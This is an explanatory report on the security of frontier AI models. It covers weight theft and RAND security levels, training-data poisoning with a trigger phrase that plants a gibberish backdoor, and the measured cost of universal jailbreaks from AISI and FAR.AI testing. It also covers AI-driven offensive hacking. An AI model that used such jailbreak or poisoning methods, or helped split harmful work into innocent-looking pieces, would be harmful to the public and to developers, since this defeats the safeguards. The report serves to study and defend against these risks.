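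Hiring may be harder still. In her talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft standard instead has companies do their own vetting, with interviews for the most sensitive posts and repeat checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a top intelligence service without government help.

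A narrower design could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that runs finished models but does not train them. The design divides the system into small, separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended. RAND says builders could start now with proven technology, and it recommends the design for national security and emergency work. It does not recommend general use, because operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. The design also does not protect models during training, which developers must do elsewhere.

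The team behind RAND's 2024 report proposed full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities in a paper published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. They expect the facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. They argue that companies will not pay for them, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to competitors that spend less on security.

### Research ideas are harder to protect

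A state could also steal the knowledge needed to build its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on techniques would need about eight times as much computing as its rival for the same result.

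The weights are one enormous file, and a company can lock up every copy. A technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data does almost nothing to protect it. It also exists in many places, including laptops, chat messages, meeting notes and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal such techniques, and the experts they consulted rated recruiting staff and exploiting careless talk as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

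Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no single person has all of it. At the highest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, remote work is forbidden, travel is restricted, and staff might have to live on site. These rules hinder research, which often progresses by combining ideas from different areas. Experts generally did not dispute that strict measures were needed or that they would disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether particular measures were worth the disruption.

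Known thefts from AI companies are consistent with this view. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology and stole details of its design, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual, and they did not tell the FBI. In 2024 US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of uploading more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. He allegedly copied the material into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A colleague allegedly scanned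 the engineer's badge at the office to make it seem that he was there.

Stolen weights are more useful than stolen techniques to a state that lacks the chips to train a new model. A state with its own large data centres may gain more from the techniques, because it can also use them to improve its later models.

### Can anyone withstand a top-priority state operation?

RAND's experts gave answers at both extremes. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the leading states. Others said no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

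One argument that defence is possible is that a locked-down system has little to do. Most break-ins exploit weaknesses that come with complexity, such as a forgotten server, an old software library or an employee with more access than the job requires. An enclave that runs a small amount of checked code, on hardware with one narrow exit for data, has few places for such weaknesses. A state that knows of secret flaws in Windows or iPhones cannot use them against an enclave that uses neither. An intruder who got in would still have to move terabytes of data through that exit for months without being noticed.

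Sceptics reply that defenders cannot test a system against methods they have never heard of. RAND's own report supports this. Most advanced attackers stay hidden for years, and states have used entirely new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Defenders also have to trust people and things outside the enclave, including chip factories, builders, guards and the engineers who sign the code. As with layered filters, the eight layers of SL5 may share a weakness, since one recruited engineer or one altered chip might defeat several of them.

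The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It reached them on USB drives, using several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about. It also infected many thousands of other computers but did nothing to the machinery attached to them, because it acted only where it found the industrial controllers and motor settings used at Natanz. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges, probably wrecking about a thousand, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Customising the attack took detailed knowledge of the plant and probably years of work.

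Stuxnet showed that disconnecting a network is not enough. It is weaker evidence about theft, which requires getting a huge file out rather than a small program in. Iran's plant also lacked most of what SL5 requires, such as a ban on unapproved software. Stuxnet suggests that isolating a data centre would protect better against theft of the weights than against sabotage, because limits on outgoing data cannot prevent sabotage. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting as rivals' models become equally good, since a state would then gain little by stealing a competitor's model but could gain a lot by damaging it.

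### Where the companies stand

Companies do not say which of RAND's levels they have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. If she was right, most were not yet secure against a capable criminal group. According to IFP's proposal, no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. This is consistent with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excludes state-backed attackers from the threats its security should stop.

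Two incidents in October 2026 showed how close outsiders and insiders can get. In one, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former US government staff, broke into Anthropic's business systems. Its human researchers tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then found a way in through another company's business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said that they also reached contact and account details of some customers and partners, but not source code or model weights. It cut off the access the same day.

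Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to shape the story. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) notes that Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, while Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. The incident is poor evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights, because Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and a hostile intelligence service would have stayed longer and gone further. Cathedral did reach some messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, and research ideas can leak through messages like these.

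The second case began on September 30, when OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on October 9. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say he planned to place more devices around the building.

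Nobody has shown that a state was behind the microphone in OpenAI's meeting room. Prosecutors say that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project, but the complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors leave open whether he wanted to help a government or his own business prospects. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and a court later released him on bond, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Whatever the motive, a microphone in a meeting room picks up plans and ideas, which securing the model weights does not protect.

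In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI had got into OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours, starting from its public developer forum. Infobae reports that they spent under $3,000 on AI, which is within the budget of an OC2 operation, and received a $6,500 reward. It concludes that the laboratories guard their models closely but protect the rest of their business like any ordinary company. The three cases support Infobae's view of the wider business, but they don't test how well the models are guarded, because none of the intruders is reported to have made a serious attempt to steal the weights.

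### Corrupting the training data

An attacker who cannot get into a company can still reach the public web pages where the company collects training data. Researchers long assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

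The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual numbers in the weights), and gave larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers trained several copies of each model to check that the results were not due to chance.

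One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked on models of every size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion used to train the largest, yet the effect changed little. Anyone can write 250 web pages, and a state could write many times more.

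The result does not show that a state could plant a useful backdoor in a leading model. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Teaching a model to insert flaws into code or leak secrets may take many more documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made models obey harmful requests, but an outsider has much less chance of influencing that data. The attacker also has to get the pages past the developer's selection and filtering, and further training may weaken what the model learned from them.

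Defenders cannot reliably find poisoned documents. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. They admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. Poisoning does not give a state a copy of the model, so a state would mainly use it for sabotage or to make a later theft easier.

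### Why states still use protected models

States use models that have safeguards on prompts, which they would have little reason to do if those safeguards mattered only to weaker attackers. For example, Anthropic attributed a 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers broke their work into innocent-looking pieces to get Claude to do it, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). They evidently thought a better model was worth that trouble and the risk of discovery.

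The protected models' lead over open-weight models varies by task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

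A state that uses a protected model for hacking therefore gains about half a year over waiting for an open-weight model of the same ability. That can matter a great deal to an operation that depends on finding software flaws before defenders fix them, but it matters little to an agency that plans over several years, which can wait for the open-weight model and run it where no company can watch. Strong safeguards on a closed model delay such an agency only until open-weight models catch up.

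The gap also understates what a thief would gain, because it compares only publicly available models. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to be those that companies keep for their own research, where the models may help to build their successors. Outsiders cannot send prompts to an unreleased model, so a state that wants one has to steal it or build its own. The filters on the public product do not affect whether it succeeds.

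## What it costs to break a leading model's safeguards

Most attackers cannot steal a model from a guarded data centre, so they have to get past the safeguards on the products companies sell. Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues largely agree with the companies' safeguards teams that a determined attacker can do so. They disagree about whether a customised attack on a leading model is coming to require more resources, and whether it already requires enough to stop anyone better equipped than an amateur.

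In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that company documents, academic papers and social media posts disagree about how hard it is to break a model, and that on Twitter it looks very easy. Much of the disagreement arises because testers measure different things.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Testers at AISI, a government body, pose as malicious users and look for universal jailbreaks. They found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

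AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in just 10 minutes by finding and exploiting a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a customised attack, a new universal jailbreak.

Seven hours is a large increase but still not much work. At an assumed $300 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $2,100, which is more than RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 but well within OC2's $10,000. But few people have the expert's skill, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems and one kind of misuse, so it cannot show that the effort required is rising steadily. AISI also cautions that it measured whether the models complied, not whether a novice could have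 used the answers.

Companies safeguard biology more heavily than almost any other subject. AISI's testers often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily, even on the same model, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. One reason for the difference is that companies may build a monitoring model for a single subject. Another is that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without getting in customers' way. Safeguards also varied widely between different companies' recent models. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some models, and open-weight models were quick to break, while others took specialists many hours.

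More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Capability can even help the attacker, for example when a model can process a language that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. If so, models will not become harder to break simply because they improve, but companies can make them harder to break.

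### Results from 2026

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that the institute had still jailbroken every model it had tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several further rounds of testing around the release of the GPT-5.6 models in July. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours.

Some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them. This matters because OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so a jailbreak that works on only one request gives an attacker little help. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

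AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' verdicts as they worked. Real attackers lack this information and would probably need longer. The result is also hard to compare with the earlier seven hours for biological misuse, because both the subject and the testers' access were different. Hacking seems to be less well defended than biology. OpenAI reports that, on a set of difficult cases, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the risky biology but only 80.6% of the risky hacking.

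OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, most of an OC3 budget. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on none, though a new search might find another that works.

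### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of jailbreaks comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that also tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models in June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques frame the harmful request, some add to it or disguise it, and some follow up on the model's first answer. They can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work.

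The requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it from any subject where it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then tested those that worked on at least half of them on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one subject.

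| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the average cost is the total spent on the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The red-teamer's expertise made a large difference on both models. Against Grok, about 6% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. Against Gemini, the shares were under 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to either model. These attacks did best in the same subjects as the random ones, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more reliably rather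 than found new ones.

Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other four subjects. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no universal jailbreaks in either search. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which supports AISI's view that effort matters most.

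Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. This fits AISI's finding that companies defend biology best, but grading errors may be part of the reason. People who checked a sample of answers found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. These errors probably had little effect on the results for Claude and GPT, since the same check found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from earlier versions of those models.

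### What "more than $14,000" means

When every attack fails, a tester cannot calculate the average cost of a successful one, so Timm and colleagues estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend.

Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks at $10 each, and all of them fail. If 1% of such attacks worked, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks work. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after n attempts that all fail, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/n. An attacker choosing at random from the same collection would need more than 100 attempts on average to succeed, at a cost of more than $1,000.

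In this example, the lower bound is a third of the $3,000 that the tester spent. A tester who spent $30,000 on the same model without success could have reported a bound of $10,000. The bound therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model, and cannot be used to tell which of two unbroken models is stronger. FAR.AI reports the same bound, $14,200, for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on the two weaker models.

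The bound also assumes that attackers pick at random from FAR.AI's collection. Someone with a better method might spend far less. But if nothing in the collection works, an attacker could spend any amount on it and still fail.

Even the prices for the weaker models depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives hacking as Grok's weakest subject, at a simple average of $24 per universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also used a second method, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and gives less weight to near-copies of the same idea. By that method, hacking costs $206, making it the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. Grok was the cheapest model to break by both methods, followed by Gemini.

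### A test of generic attacks

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running a separate search against every model would have cost too much. They often combined known techniques in new ways, but used each combination unchanged on every model. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to generic attacks. They say adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

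The omission matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in the week of July 13. Yet OpenAI's July 9 system card reports that AISI had found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI had worked to fix those jailbreaks by then, but AISI expected to find more. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that an automated attack defeated the classifiers then guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for $330 and $210 in queries, respectively. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

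FAR.AI's prices are more useful for comparing products than for estimating what a state would pay. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another, so getting dangerous help costs only as much as breaking the safeguards of the least protected model that can do the job. In July, that could be a few hundred dollars for someone with FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI therefore wants every developer to meet a minimum standard, based on defences that some companies already use.

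AISI doubts anyone can ensure that every capable model is well defended, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. It still sees value in protecting the most capable and widely used models. Strong safeguards on these models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap to obtain and common, giving governments and other defenders time to prepare.

### Hours, dollars and success rates

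The number of hours it takes to break a model's safeguards depends on the attackers' skill. AISI's testers have spent years attacking safeguards, and a criminal group would have to hire people with that experience or train its own. The time also depends on what the attackers know about the system. The "within hours" figure for GPT-5.6 comes from experts with inside information, so it is a better estimate for an attacker who has bribed an employee than for one who has only bought a subscription.

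FAR.AI's dollar figures are the price of queries for an attacker who already has the tools. In the formula for when an attack is worthwhile, they belong mostly to the cost of each use (c), not the cost of development (D). Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without those tools, the figures show which models are harder to break but not how much breaking them would cost.

Developing an attack can cost far more than the queries it uses. The attack by Davies and colleagues took months of work. If that meant two people working for three months at $15,000 a month each, development would have cost $90,000, more than 250 times the larger of the two query bills. A criminal syndicate could afford both the research and the queries, but a lone hacker could afford only the queries.

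A success rate measures how often an attack works, but not what each attempt costs. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time may suit someone who can make thousands of cheap, automated attempts, but it is of little use to someone whose account the company closes after ten. The rate also depends on how long the tester persists. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan, in tests from December 2026, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A rate measured on the first attempt would therefore make them look stronger than they are.

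### Rating severity and ease separately

Companies and outside testers also disagree about how much a given jailbreak matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors complain that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and do not guarantee that they will act on them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he is describing his own group's dealings with the companies.

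The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks used for hacking in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two scores measure severity, based on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than other available tools and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two measure likelihood, based on how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to find. The score for ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes heavy spending on queries, special access or specialised computing, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

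Adding severity and likelihood scores together can underrate customised attacks. Suppose a funded team secretly develops a jailbreak that unlocks all of a model's hacking abilities, but only specialists could find or use it. It might score 6 out of 6 for severity and 0 out of 6 for likelihood, a total of 6. A weak trick that anyone can copy from a forum might score 2 for severity and 6 for likelihood, a total of 8. The draft partly guards against this, because the score for going beyond existing tools limits how far the other scores can move the final rating.

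A company deciding what to repair first might reasonably start with the forum trick, since thousands of people could use it. A ministry worried about one intelligence service should care more about the secret jailbreak. The jailbreak's low likelihood score should not reassure it much, because the score describes attackers in general, not the one team that already has the jailbreak. The score can also change suddenly. Under Anthropic's similar draft from July, a technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability but gets the full score once it is public.

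The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. Even a finished version would describe only known jailbreaks, so it wouldn't show how much it would cost to find a new one.

### A test that would settle the question

The best way to learn what a customised attack costs is to pay a team to attempt one under realistic conditions. The team would have a fixed budget, ordinary customer accounts and no inside information, and it could revise its attack along the way. The company would monitor accounts, ban users and fix weaknesses as usual, without knowing which accounts belonged to the team. The team would record everything it spent, including salaries, failed attempts and replacement accounts. Independent experts would then judge whether the answers the team got from the model would have helped a real project.

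No test so far meets all of these conditions. FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt, AISI's testers had inside information about GPT-5.6, and Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. Anthropic's bounty hunters could adapt, but they were volunteers competing for prizes, not a funded team.

Several teams would have to try, because a single team might succeed by luck or fail for lack of skill. Tests with budgets of $10,000 and $1 million, the limits of RAND's OC2 and OC3, would show which attackers the safeguards stop. Repeating the tests on each new model would show whether the safeguards are getting more expensive to break. If most teams with $1 million failed, that would be good evidence that the filters stop organised criminals. If most teams with $10,000 succeeded, even a single professional hacker could afford to break the safeguards. Probably only a government would fund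 a test at the OC4 level.

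## Whether AI makes expert attacks cheap and helps defenders as much

Most of the cost of a customised attack is skilled labour, so AI that can do this work will make such attacks much cheaper. Most organisations have relied on those skills being rare. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that in April 2026 the UK's business secretary, Liz Kendall, told business leaders that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing.

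### Attacker scarcity

Irregular, which tests how well AI models can hack, uses the term "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale* for the assumption that few people can carry out expert intrusions. For example, a software company with 50 employees runs little risk of one, even if its defences are poor, because those people have more valuable targets. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

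Under the earlier formula, leaving development costs aside, an attack pays if the value of success exceeds c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose an intrusion takes an expert 80 hours at $300 an hour and works half the time. Then c/p is $48,000, and a firm that would pay a ransom of only $30,000 is not worth attacking. If AI does the same work for $500, the threshold falls to $1,000. These figures are invented, but they show how cheaper labour can make a firm a target even if its own security doesn't change. The scarcity of experts also protects firms that would be worth attacking, because an expert who can manage only a few intrusions a year will choose richer victims.

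AI can have this effect by carrying out only part of an attack. Irregular divides an intrusion into steps, such as surveying the target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network. Only some steps need a specialist, and a less skilled person can manage the rest. One of Irregular's test tasks, Spell Bound, involves an unusual digital signature scheme. The model has to work out the disguised mathematics, find the flaw and forge signatures with limited computing power. Until recently, such tasks separated experts from the best models.

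Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes expert-led tests in which Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

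### The simulated company network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way through. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. To succeed, a model had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can reuse.

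| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

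Even an amateur could afford these prices. At $168 a run, a criminal syndicate with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Twelve successes in a row also suggest that the model is reliable, because a model with a success rate below 78% would have at most about a 5% chance of achieving this (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't show what share of other networks the model could compromise.

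The $168 does not include the cost of getting into the network, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so a criminal would need a jailbreak or a model without safeguards. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that the network had automated defences but no security team. If a team had been watching, an intruder might have had to work slowly or start again after losing access. Diario TI adds that one Windows protection for passwords was off and that the network had no cloud services or real users.

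In other ways, the test may understate the danger. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The $168 is best understood as the price of the work that remains once an attacker is inside a network that nobody is monitoring.

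### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method of proving who sent a message (a digital signature scheme) that is designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

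HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but did not know whether anyone could find one efficiently. The model found one, so an attacker now only has to solve a standard problem in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions to recover the key for a version of size n, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains.

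| Version | Estimated work to recover a key before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

HAWK's designers had published a weakened version, HAWK-256, as a challenge, and a single server recovered one of its keys within hours. Breaking HAWK-512 now takes about four trillion times less work than before but remains impractical. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. HAWK left the competition on July 29, the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

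A $100,000 bill is too high for a lone professional at OC2 but only a tenth of the OC3 budget limit. An attack on an algorithm can also be used against everyone who relies on that algorithm, so the development cost per target can be very small. However, the figure covers only the cost of running the model on a project that succeeded, not salaries or failed projects. Outsiders also could not buy unrestricted access to the model.

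The task also suited AI because HAWK's design was public, nobody could notice the attempts, and the model could check its ideas by running code. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that the attack applied known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. This is still a concern for defenders, because many customised attacks are put together in the same way.

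Such results are still unusual. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests models' ability to break ciphers and related schemes, five models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of those schemes were broken through a real flaw in the design. Most of the others had mistakes in their code or specification.

### What attackers do in practice

In the attacks seen so far, attackers have used AI mostly for simpler work. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used autonomous tools, some of them free to download, that were designed for companies to test their own security. These tools look for systems exposed to the internet, try weak passwords and abuse the interfaces programs use to exchange data, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

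The NCSC found that the attackers used no new weaknesses or tools. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and they ran them on inexpensive open models or through illicit resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

These are generic attacks in much larger numbers. An attacker who can get in by guessing a password has no reason to build a customised attack. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes: public-facing applications, phishing, stolen or misused accounts, or remote access services. Organisations with old weaknesses that nobody had bothered to exploit are therefore the first to lose the protection they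 had when attacks were scarce.

The NCSC can count only the incidents people notice, and victims are less likely to notice attacks that use an unknown flaw. Criminals also tend to work with older models. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, an open-weight model with similar skills would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement cannot predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability, but Haigh also expects this capability to reach open-weight models during 2027.

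### The case for the defender

Defenders can use the same models as attackers and can start earlier. A company has its own source code and permission to test it, and may get a new model before the public does. Software contains a finite number of flaws, and fixing one stops every attacker from using it, including a state that had kept it secret. Ed Skoudis, who runs a security-testing company, said in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that defenders had a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" before attackers have equally good models.

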